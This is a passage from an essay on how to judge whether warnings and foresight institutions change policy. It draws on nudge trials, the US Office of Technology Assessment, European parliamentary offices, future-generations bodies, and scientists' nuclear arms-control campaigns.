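| Hjort and colleagues | Use of tax reminders | The reminders work as well as they did in earlier trials |
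| DellaVigna and colleagues | Use of the tested messages | The messages go on working |

Researchers use early measures such as clicks because they can count them within days, while a law may take ten years and depend on an election. But an early measure can rise while decisions stay the same, and it can also miss a real effect. For example, if a briefing persuades a legislator to drop a harmful bill, researchers won't detect that effect by searching bills for language from the research.

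These measures would also be poor targets. Funders who judged a foresight institution by clicks would give it an incentive to send alarming stories, and judging it by mentions in bills would encourage it to help with bills that were going to pass anyway. It would be better to agree in advance on a few decisions that a warning ought to affect and, before officials hear the warning, to record what they plan to do.

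### From tax letters to unprecedented dangers

In these trials, governments most readily adopted measures that were cheap and familiar. The tax letters had also been proven to work, but the proof may have mattered little. Officials in Brazil gave larger studies more weight, but less than the difference in size seemed to justify, and American cities were almost as likely to adopt a message that had failed as one that had succeeded. Officials seem to respond less to the strength of evidence than they should, which helps people who raise false alarms as much as it helps an institution whose evidence is necessarily thin.

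Researchers chose cheap measures because they are easy to study, so nobody has randomly varied the cost to see how much it matters. Still, there are good reasons to expect less success with costly measures. Suppose a foresight institution wants a law making DNA suppliers screen their customers. A Brazilian mayor can order reminder letters alone, but this law would need a majority in the legislature and probably the cooperation of other countries. Suppliers might well lobby against paying for screening, whereas nobody lobbies against reminder letters. A mayor who sends the letters can see more tax coming in within a year. Successful screening has no visible result, so a minister who wants to cut the budget can cite the lack of incidents. Above all, screening would be a new routine, and American cities usually dropped new routines, even ones that only involved sending a postcard.

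The earlier worked example assumed a 0.3 chance that a warning would change the decision once it reached decision-makers. American cities adopted 27% of messages that they had helped to write, even though the messages cost almost nothing and nobody opposed them. A 0.3 chance therefore seems too high for an expensive law against a danger that has never occurred.

These experiments give little evidence about how a government would respond to a frightening near miss. People care more about their children's lives than about late tax payments, and a threat of mass death may move politicians in a way that a better-worded letter can't. Governments also make large changes suddenly, often after a crisis, when they adopt ideas that had been available for years. A six-month trial will nearly always miss such a moment.

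The experiments do offer some practical guidance for ordinary times. Officials are much more likely to adopt a new measure when it is part of an existing routine, so an institution should attach its precautions to something they already do. A safety inspector who already visits laboratories could add a question about who has access to dangerous samples. This also favours Beckstead and Ord's plan to add existential risks to existing government work over plans that start from nothing. Where no routine exists, requiring ministers to answer each warning within a fixed time would create one, with a named person responsible for it. Without a routine, even a minister who agrees with a warning may never act on it.

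### Testing warnings about catastrophes

Researchers can run experiments on catastrophic risks with sitting politicians. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes three survey experiments on nuclear threats, the last with 117 British members of Parliament in October 2024. Participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons and either Vladimir Putin or an automated AI system controlled the launch. In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, participants thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat if the AI system was in control. They were also more opposed to defying the threat in that case.

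Researchers often test such questions on the public because politicians are hard to recruit. A review of 162 paired experiments, cited in *Out of the Loop Again*, found that politicians and other elites responded in the same direction as the public more than 98% of the time. But other studies have found larger gaps between elites and the public on nuclear issues, so results from the public are a less reliable guide there. Politicians who take a survey are also giving opinions about an invented crisis, and their answers have no consequences for them.

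Research on what policymakers think about AI is at an early stage. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one previous survey of American policymakers on the subject, which covered 690 local officials. Campaigners are already briefing many politicians. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is a campaigner's account of holding more than 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026. Such an account can be useful to other campaigners, but without a comparison group it can't show how many of the politicians would have taken up the issue without a briefing.

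A group like this could find out at little additional cost by choosing at random which members of Parliament to approach first. It could brief half of the 650 members of the House of Commons and then count how many in each half backed a specific measure, such as compulsory testing of advanced AI systems. If 10% of the unbriefed members backed it, the trial would have roughly a five in six chance of detecting a rise to 18% among those briefed, but would probably miss a rise to 13%. Members also talk to each other, which would make the two halves more alike and hide part of the effect.

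The same trial could test whether politicians can tell a well-supported warning from a poorly supported one. Some briefings would cover dangers with fairly strong evidence and others dangers with weak evidence, and each would describe its evidence honestly. If members supported action equally for both kinds of danger, a foresight institution would have to do most of the filtering itself before sending warnings to Parliament.

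## Advisory bodies that governments created, weakened or abolished

The trials with legislators and mayors lasted two years at most, but a foresight institution may need decades to show results. Researchers can't randomly assign advisory bodies to parliaments, but they can study what happened when governments created or closed them, as a rough natural experiment. The main flaw is that governments don't create or close these bodies at random. A parliament usually creates one when it already wants advice, and may close one after an election that would have changed its decisions anyway.

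The best-known case is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked for Congress from 1974 until 1995.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Two motives lay behind the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In the 1960s Congress was spending more and more on science but relied heavily on the president's experts for advice about it, and it wanted advice of its own. Emilio Daddario, a Democrat who led a House subcommittee on science, also wanted someone to anticipate the side effects of new technology, particularly on the environment. Kunkle (1995) argues in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that the first motive mattered more. Critics had called technology assessment a disguised form of regulation, so Daddario emphasised the information it would give Congress, and supporters assured members that the office wouldn't make policy. Congress then kept such tight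 control that OTA mostly answered committees' questions instead of watching for dangers on its own.

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave OTA the basic function of providing "early indications" of the good and bad effects of technology. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the chair alternated between the two houses. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Greely's scanning groups would not have this power, though OTA apparently never used it, according to Keiper's *Science and Congress* (2005).

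A typical study went through four stages:

1. A committee chair asked for it, and the committee's senior member from the other party had to agree.
2. The board approved the request. The board could also propose studies itself, as could OTA's director after consulting the board.
3. A small staff team reviewed the evidence with the help of outside experts, critics and people with a stake in the subject.
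4. The team published a report that set out several policy options without recommending one.

Most OTA reports took 18 to 24 months and cost around half a million dollars. OTA had fewer than 200 staff but consulted perhaps 2,000 outsiders a year. It produced about 750 publications, including a few hundred book-length assessments as well as background papers and case studies.

The balanced board didn't keep politics out at first. Several members placed their own aides on the staff, and in 1977 a Republican left the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Russell Peterson, who became director soon after, ended these staff appointments even though a senator threatened to halve the budget.

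Peterson also tried to make OTA look further ahead. He drew up a list of large subjects, such as water supply, food and disease prevention, with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. Keiper considers this the kind of work OTA was meant to do and hadn't yet done. But the list also included population growth and mentioned contraception, which angered Senator Orrin Hatch, a member of the board. Peterson resigned in 1979, partly to end the quarrel. John and MacAskill want research institutes that choose their own subjects, and this episode suggests that such institutes would make enemies faster than ones that wait for requests from legislators.

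### Following reports to decisions

OTA's admirers often cite its work on polygraphs. In February 1983 Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, asked OTA to review the science. In March President Reagan ordered agencies to use polygraphs more in investigating leaks, and in June the Pentagon proposed using them to screen people with access to certain secrets.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) reviewed the existing research. It found that polygraphs did better than chance in criminal investigations, though with many errors, and that no acceptable research supported using them to screen staff. In the report's example, 50 of 1,000 employees are guilty and the test is right 95% of the time, so it catches about 47 guilty people and wrongly accuses about 47 innocent ones. Horizon scans also produce many false alarms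 because real threats are rare among the possibilities they screen.

The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, an essay in favour of reviving OTA, suggests that Congress delayed the Pentagon's plan because of these findings. But Brooks secured the delay on 26 July, and OTA didn't present its findings until October, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983). The committee had concluded in 1965 and 1976 that science didn't support the polygraph, so OTA gave Brooks better arguments for a view his committee already held. This was tactical use, although the arguments may have persuaded other members.

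OTA more plausibly influenced the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which strictly limited the use of polygraphs by private employers. Keiper thinks Congress passed it largely because of OTA's findings, and a lack of evidence that screening works is a natural reason to pass a law against it. But people also objected to polygraphs because of concerns about privacy and fairness, which OTA hadn't studied, so Congress might have passed a similar law without the report.

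Missile defence was much more contentious. In 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. In April 1984 a physicist on contract to OTA concluded that the system was too unlikely to work as advertised to guide national policy. The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the three as unsympathetic to missile defence. OTA published a more balanced report in 1985. In a third report, in 1988, it concluded that the system could destroy at best "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles.

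Keiper writes that the last report helped Democrats argue for scaling back the programme. Many of them already opposed it, so the report may have affected the size of the cuts more than the decision to make them. Many Republicans also held a grudge against OTA because of the report.

The largest measurable benefit came from OTA's 1994 review of a plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers for the Social Security Administration. OTA judged the upgrade sound but found that officials hadn't thought enough about how they would use the machines. Keiper reports that Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars, enough to fund OTA for more than ten years. This is instrumental use, and probably the strongest link of the three, because Congress worked directly from the options in the report. But the General Accounting Office, another agency of Congress, had already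 pointed out several problems with the plan.

Only one of these well-known examples involves foresight about a catastrophe. In 1993 OTA warned that 100 kilograms of anthrax, released over Washington in the right weather, could kill up to three million people. Members of Congress cited the report in November 2001, after somebody had mailed anthrax to senators and journalists. The report gave Congress reliable information in a crisis, but The New Republic's account doesn't indicate that anyone had used it to prepare for an attack.

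OTA may have had more influence in less visible ways. Bruce Bimber, who traces its relationship with Congress in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, thought it rarely swung votes but often helped committees frame issues, which is conceptual use. Former staff say that a report sometimes persuaded Congress to drop a bill. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, about half called OTA "very" useful and none called it "not useful". That counters the complaint that nobody read the reports, but staff could find a report useful without changing any decision because of it.

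### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $20 million a year, or 1% of that spending, and closing it showed that they were serious about the cuts. House and Senate negotiators agreed on 27 July 1995 to end its funding, Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. OTA closed two months later. A proposal to keep most of its staff within the Congressional Research Service for $15 million a year had failed. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created OTA, so it could still reopen the office by funding it.

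Critics said OTA was slow. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that its reports often arrived well after Congress had made up its mind. Former staff reply that OTA studied problems that build slowly rather than emergencies, and that they briefed committees before studies were finished. Slow studies do little harm if they start early enough, but OTA usually waited for a committee to request one, and by then the committee might need an answer within weeks.

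The charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work was weaker. Ron Packard, who made the case for closure in the House, praised OTA's "invaluable service" but said that the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, pointed out that only 4% of the General Accounting Office's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering. For OTA's research staff, the figure was 58%, according to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Congress later spent years building up scientific expertise at the General Accounting Office, which would have been unnecessary if the office had been able to take over OTA's work in 1995.

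Many Republicans also believed that OTA was biased towards the left, and the quarrels over Kennedy and missile defence had reinforced this belief. But a 1993 study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. Even the Heritage Foundation, which accused some of the staff of trying to discredit missile defence, had praised OTA's independence and quality controls. An honest adviser will sometimes reach a conclusion that helps one party, so the dispute over missile defence doesn't prove bias. However, the 1984 paper hadn't gone through OTA's usual panels. A foresight institution should follow its own procedures most carefully on the subjects where people most expect it to be partisan.

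OTA had few defenders. It worked mainly for committee chairs, and Keiper writes that the many new members of Congress hardly knew it existed.

### What Congress has instead

The effect of closing OTA on Congress is difficult to measure. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit body that advises on government, reported that the number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015 and that committees were holding far fewer hearings. These changes would have made Congress less able to deal with technical subjects even if OTA had survived. A fairer test would compare subjects on which OTA finished a report shortly before it closed with subjects on which it had to abandon one, because Congress would have faced both under the same leaders and with the same shortage of staff.

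Some of OTA's work moved to the National Academies, which advise the government on science and hired about fifty former OTA staff. Academies panels usually have to agree on a recommendation, whereas OTA described several options and the disagreements behind them. The Academies have also often taken longer than OTA did. Federal agencies usually pay for the studies that Congress orders, so an agency that dislikes a study can delay its funding.

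OTA's main successor is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office. It began assessing technologies with a trial study of biometric border controls in 2002 and had produced 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. Duffany's *Bring back the OTA* (2025) quotes GAO as saying it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019. GAO also publishes short explanatory papers, and in November 2024 it issued its first report on technologies that might affect Americans within ten years. It planned to repeat the report every year, which would give Congress more regular horizon scanning than OTA did.

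But this work depends on a much larger agency, which also investigates whether the president is spending money legally. In 2025 a House bill would have cut GAO's budget by 40% to 49% (accounts differ), and its head warned that he would have to curtail investment in science and technology. Congress kept the budget roughly flat, but almost 200 people still left, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that a Senate draft for 2027 would raise the budget by nearly 6%, to $860 million, while the House version would cut it by 25%. GAO has also had no permanent head since 2025. Congress could therefore lose its technology assessments over a dispute about presidential spending, even if nobody objected to the assessments themselves.

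Members of Congress have tried to revive OTA many times. The House approved $6 million for it in 2019, but the final law left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount, less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget after adjusting for inflation. On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to reopen it as the Congressional Office of Technology. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* notes that the bill specified no funding and had only about two months to pass. Democrats, who have sponsored most of these bills, take control of Congress in January 2027, so a new attempt may do better, though an office that only one party wanted would be in danger whenever the other party won.

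Other proposals would build on GAO. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would establish GAO's science team in law for ten years, give it $13.4 million a year and require it to do horizon scanning. The commission was still looking for sponsors for the bill in July 2026. It also drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, which would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. The National Academy of Public Administration had recommended such an adviser in 2019. The academy didn't consider reviving OTA, because Congress had spent nearly two decades giving the job to GAO. One member of its panel also doubted that support for a new OTA would last, since Congress had chosen for 25 years not to fund one.

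Companies supply much of the missing advice. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes their briefings as filling a gap in Congress's knowledge of AI. It puts Meta's lobbying costs last year at $26 million, about twice what the Tech FUTURES Act would spend annually.

### Parliamentary offices in Europe

Several European parliaments set up technology assessment offices while OTA was still operating. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with money from donors. Parliament later took over the funding and made the office permanent in 2001. POST is best known for its four-page briefings, which any member can read before a debate. Its board includes members of both houses and outside experts.

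Germany's office, known as TAB, is closer to OTA. TAB has produced long reports for the Bundestag since 1990, and a parliamentary committee decides what it studies. The Bundestag contracts the work to a research institute in Karlsruhe, so it can end the arrangement when a contract runs out, but it has renewed the contract for more than thirty years.

In 2011 a TAB report examined a long power cut across a large part of Germany and concluded that supplies of food, water and medical care would start to break down within days. Emergency planners have cited it ever since. It seems to have mostly influenced how they think about power cuts, which they came to see as a threat to nearly everything else at once.

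There is less evidence on whether these offices change particular decisions. In a 2017 study, POST and University College London surveyed and interviewed people in the British Parliament about how they used research, and found that the credibility of the source mattered a good deal. Such a study can explain why people use a POST briefing, but it can't show what they would have done without it.

These offices have outlived OTA, perhaps because they serve more members or cost less. The political system may matter as much. According to Transformer, civil servants develop more of the policy in a parliamentary system, while Congress has to write the laws itself. An office like POST therefore has less effect on legislation than OTA could have had, and politicians have less reason to attack it. European offices aren't always safe, either. In 2012 Denmark's Board of Technology, famous for conferences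 at which ordinary citizens questioned experts, ceased to be a public body and continued as a private foundation.

### Bodies for future generations

Some countries have gone beyond advice on technology and created bodies to protect the interests of people who can't vote yet. The four best known have very different powers.

| Body | Main powers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future (1993) | Writes Parliament's reply to a government report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |
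| Israel's Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Could demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | No new commissioner after 2006; abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations (2008) | Could investigate complaints, obtain documents, challenge permits and take part in court cases | Became a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner (2016) | Can review public bodies and make recommendations that they must answer publicly | Still working |

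The Finnish committee consists of 17 members of Parliament. The government has to present a report on long-term issues once in each parliamentary term, and the committee responds to it. The committee rarely deals with bills, so it is hard to credit it with any particular law. Its clearest effect is to give ministers a fixed occasion to discuss the distant future with members of Parliament. It may also influence future ministers, such as Jyrki Katainen, who chaired the committee before becoming prime minister.

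Israel's commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, could ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, and a delay can be a serious threat when a government wants to pass something quickly. Some members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, thought he interfered too much in their work, and no one replaced him when his term ended. Shoham and his deputy, Nira Lamay, wrote one of the main accounts of what the commission achieved, and they were hardly neutral.

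The Hungarian ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, dealt mostly with the environment. He objected to a straw-burning power plant planned near the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site, and the plant was never built. Supporters count this as a success for his office, but local winemakers also fought the plant, so his objection may have helped without being decisive.

The decision people most often connect with the Welsh commissioner is the 2019 cancellation of a motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the commissioner at the time, had argued that the road was incompatible with the law on future generations. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road even though a planning inspector had supported it. He said the cost was reason enough, and that he also gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had. Howe's arguments may have affected how he weighed the damage, but he would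 apparently have cancelled the road on cost alone. More generally, a committee of the Welsh parliament concluded in 2021 that public bodies had been slow to change how they worked, partly because of short-term funding.

### Do stronger powers lead to abolition?

The two bodies that could most easily obstruct a government both lost their independence within a few years, while the Finnish and Welsh bodies have survived. John and MacAskill base their advice to start with weaker bodies on those two failures, but there are only four cases. If two of the four had failed at random, there would be a one in six chance that they were the two most able to obstruct a government.

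Hungary's ombudsman for future generations might have lost his independence even if he had never challenged a permit, because the government that won a two-thirds majority in 2010 wrote a new constitution that merged several specialised ombudsmen into one office. Congress also abolished OTA, which couldn't delay or block anything.

A better explanation may be that a body survives when enough legislators would miss it. Members of Parliament sit on Finland's committee, and any member of the British Parliament can use POST's briefings. OTA mostly served committee chairs, and Israel's commissioner mainly made the Knesset's work harder. This explanation does account for OTA, but it is easy to find a pattern that fits so few cases.

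The 2026 bill to revive OTA seems designed to address this problem. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval and would get an answer within 14 days. The board would also try to balance major studies between the parties, and the director would have to publish figures on whose requests the office had completed. These changes should win the office more supporters than OTA had. But quick requests from hundreds of members could easily take up all its time, so Congress would need to reserve some staff for horizon scanning.

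## Nuclear scientists and arms control

Nuclear physicists began warning governments about the atomic bomb, their own invention, before it was used and almost thirty years before the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened. Their campaigns are the best-documented attempts by scientists to change state policy on an extreme risk. Some campaigns failed, and others were followed by major treaties, though those treaties may have had other causes.

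### How historians test a claim of influence

Historians first check whether a warning arrived before the decision it might have affected. They then look for minutes and letters that record what officials read and what reasons they gave each other. They compare these records with what the officials said later, allowing for faulty memories and the wish to look wise. They also consider whether the government may have had other reasons for its decision.

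Political scientists call this method process tracing. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) describes several of its tests. In a hoop test, researchers look for evidence that should exist if the claim is true. Failing to find it casts serious doubt on the claim, but finding it only means the claim could still be true. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but failing to find it proves little.

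The reasoning roughly follows Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a historian initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning changed a decision. The figures in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the claim is false | Probability of the claim if found | Probability of the claim if not found |
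|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: officials received the warning before they decided | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun: private minutes give the warning as the reason | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

In *Explaining the Cold War's end*, Evangelista (2014) applies these tests to the Soviet troop cuts that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1988. Economic decline passes the hoop test, but too easily to be much help, because people had complained about the Soviet economy for decades. Some Western analysts had a more specific theory, that Soviet generals supported restraint so they could modernise their weapons later. The analysts' main example was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, but memoirs and internal documents later revealed that he had lost his job after demanding more money for advanced weapons immediately.

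Nobody has found documents in which other generals argued for deep cuts. Evangelista treats this as evidence against the theory, because Gorbachev was looking for reform-minded officers and they had good reason to speak up. A lack of documents is much weaker evidence when people had reason to hide their views or the records are closed, as with much of the advice that Soviet scientists gave their leaders.

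### The bomb and the law that followed

In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was considering how to use the atomic bomb. On 2 June the physicist Arthur Compton told staff at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago about the committee's findings. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the flurry of activity that followed. On 11 June, seven of the laboratory's scientists completed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on the bomb's political consequences. It urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, and argued that only international control could prevent an arms race.

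The Franck Report came too late. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Secretary of War Henry Stimson may never have seen the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write it, later recalled feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

Other scientists did have access, and they disagreed with the Chicago group. On 16 June the committee's own panel of physicists, which included Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Science Panel (1945) also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the work before the bomb was used. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could cite eminent scientists who agreed with them.

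In July Leo Szilard, another member of the Chicago group, organised a petition to President Truman. It argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until Japan knew the terms of surrender and had refused them. Seventy scientists signed the final version. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held it back, and Truman apparently never saw it.

The Franck Report correctly predicted an arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. That doesn't prove that a demonstration would have prevented the race, since Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb. But the report showed good foresight, and it failed because it didn't reach the right people in time.

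Scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which many scientists thought would give the armed forces too much control over atomic energy. They formed a federation, briefed journalists and lobbied members of Congress. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, and in August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

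The scientists' influence is consistent with the timing, and they probably helped to stop the first bill from passing quickly. But they had powerful allies, since some senators and some of Truman's officials also wanted civilian control. The scientists also got only part of what they wanted, because the Act imposed strict secrecy on atomic research and United Nations talks on international control failed.

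The two campaigns involved many of the same people, so ability can't explain the difference. In 1945 a few officials made a secret decision within weeks. In 1946 Congress had to pass some kind of law and took most of a year to do it, and anyone could testify or write to a newspaper.

### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

In the 1950s American and Soviet bomb tests spread radioactive fallout across the world. One component, strontium-90, fell on pasture and reached children mainly through milk. The body absorbs it as if it were calcium, so it builds up in bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and other citizens in the Greater St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information began asking families to send in baby teeth.

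Families eventually gave more than 250,000 baby teeth. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the results suggested that St. Louis children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. St. Louis also had higher levels than most other American and Canadian areas studied.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (*The Appendix*, 2014) credits the Baby Tooth Survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign the treaty. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) claim only that the survey played a role in ratification.

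The survey passes the hoop test. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* reports that the results went to Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and that Eric Reiss, a Washington University physician, presented them to the Senate in support of the treaty. But the 50-fold figure can't have influenced anyone in 1963, because it depends on teeth from children born that year. Children usually start losing their baby teeth at about six, so researchers couldn't have tested many of those teeth until about 1969. The teeth available to Kennedy and the Senate came mostly from children born before 1958, when there had been less fallout.

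The closest thing to direct evidence that the baby tooth survey influenced Kennedy is his July 1963 speech, in which he warned of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* states that Kennedy cited the survey's findings. But the usually quoted passage doesn't mention teeth or St. Louis, and many other scientists had warned about fallout by then.

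The signing also has a strong rival explanation. PeaceVoice is sympathetic to the survey but accepts that Kennedy was already seeking a test ban. Negotiations had begun in 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had made both sides keener to reduce tension. The main obstacle was how to inspect underground tests, and the negotiators avoided it by leaving those tests out of the treaty.

Public concern may have mattered more in the Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority. The vote was 80 to 19, so the treaty would have failed only if at least 15 of its supporters had voted against it. To be decisive, the survey and the wider campaign against fallout would have needed to win over that many senators, directly or through their voters. The whole campaign might have done this, but the survey is unlikely to have done it alone.

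The treaty's effect on exposure is much clearer. PeaceVoice reports that average strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in four years. Radioactive decay would have reduced it by only about 9%, because strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years. Most of the fall must have come from children taking in less of it, as expected when most atmospheric testing stops. Few policies against an extreme risk have had such a clearly measured effect. But the tooth data measure exposure, not illness, and Harvard researchers are still studying the donors' health. The arms race continued, and testing moved underground.

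### How an argument crossed the Cold War

The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. They are the standard example of Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people from rival countries. Their supporters often credit them with helping to produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited each superpower to two sites for missiles that shoot down other missiles, and the two governments cut this to one in 1974.

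American scientists had concluded that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely. A country facing a defence could build more missiles to overwhelm it. Defences could also reward a surprise attack. In a hypothetical example, each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200. If one side fires all its missiles first, 800 get through. If those destroy 800 of the other side's missiles on the ground, the other side has only 200 left to fire back, and the attacker's defence can stop them all. In a crisis, each side would therefore have a reason to strike first.

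Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, examines the case for Pugwash step by step, relying mostly on Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*. The best evidence is that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after credited those meetings with the change. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, adds that American scientists proposed to their Soviet colleagues in 1964 a treaty limiting missile defences.

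At Pugwash, Soviet scientists heard the argument for limits from people they had come to trust, who explained why limits would also suit the Soviet Union. They could have read the argument in American journals, but those discussed American interests. When the conferences began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. The main sessions weren't enough by themselves, but they led to the friendships that made the private meetings possible.

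It is harder to show that the scientists changed their leaders' minds. They had the connections to do so, and Soviet officials followed the discussions closely. At a Pugwash meeting in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, which caught the leadership's attention. But Rani found very little evidence of scientists appealing directly to leaders. Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than he had hoped, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

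The Soviet government eventually used the scientists' argument in public and in private talks with the Americans. This suggests that the scientists influenced Soviet policy but doesn't prove it. Rani points out that Soviet leaders may have adopted American language simply to make negotiation easier. They had also heard the argument from American officials. In June 1967, three years after scientists began to discuss a treaty, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Kosygin, one of the two or three people who mattered most, rejected it.

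Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement with the United States, and they may have decided that missile defences didn't work, in which case they would have given up almost nothing by accepting limits. Rani thinks it about equally likely that they still had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believes, which would make the scientists' warnings crucial. On that estimate, the chance that Pugwash was decisive is at most about 50%. Rani still calls the case a "big win", which one commenter challenged. The label is too confident, but even a 50% chance of having produced a major treaty is impressive for a series of conferences.

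*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the treaty back to American experts instead. Scientists, economists and strategists in the United States, some of whom advised presidents, developed the theory of arms control. The American government based its negotiations on their ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union. The two accounts are compatible, because the same argument could have reached Moscow through both scientists and diplomats. But if the diplomats alone were enough to convince the Soviet government, the scientists' greatest achievement was persuading their own.

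Rani also doubts that the treaty slowed the arms race much, because the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly and neither country had near-term plans for a large defensive system. Its main benefit was probably political. It was part of the first package of arms agreements between the superpowers and made later talks easier.

Soviet scientists had clearer influence in the 1980s. After President Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield, which OTA also assessed, a committee of Soviet scientists studied how to respond. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* reports that they advised against building a similar system and recommended much cheaper countermeasures. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, argues that supporters of disarmament had considerable success with Soviet policy on missile defence and nuclear testing in this period. Few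 people can reach the leader in a closed political system, but a leader who agrees with them can act. When the system opened up after 1989, supporters of disarmament could campaign more freely but became less effective at getting their policies carried out.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations suggesting that a nuclear war could cause severe cooling. Soot from burning cities would rise too high for rain to wash it out and would block sunlight. The cold would make harvests fail, including in countries that no bomb had hit. Soviet scientists got similar results from their own model. Other researchers soon predicted milder cooling, and the size of the effect is still uncertain.

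Gorbachev said in 2000 that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. His testimony is valuable because he made the decisions, and the research appeared before he took office. But he was speaking more than a decade later, and he had other good reasons to reduce his arsenal, including the state of the Soviet economy. The research probably strengthened a view he was already inclined to hold. There is less evidence that it changed American policy, and Reagan's government continued with its missile shield.

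The United Nations published a study of the climatic effects of nuclear war in 1988 and is now preparing another. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists in December 2024 to study how a nuclear war would affect climate, health, farming and economies, from the first days to decades later. The panel will report in 2027 and also takes evidence from outsiders. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, for example, began as an invited contribution on what researchers still don't know.

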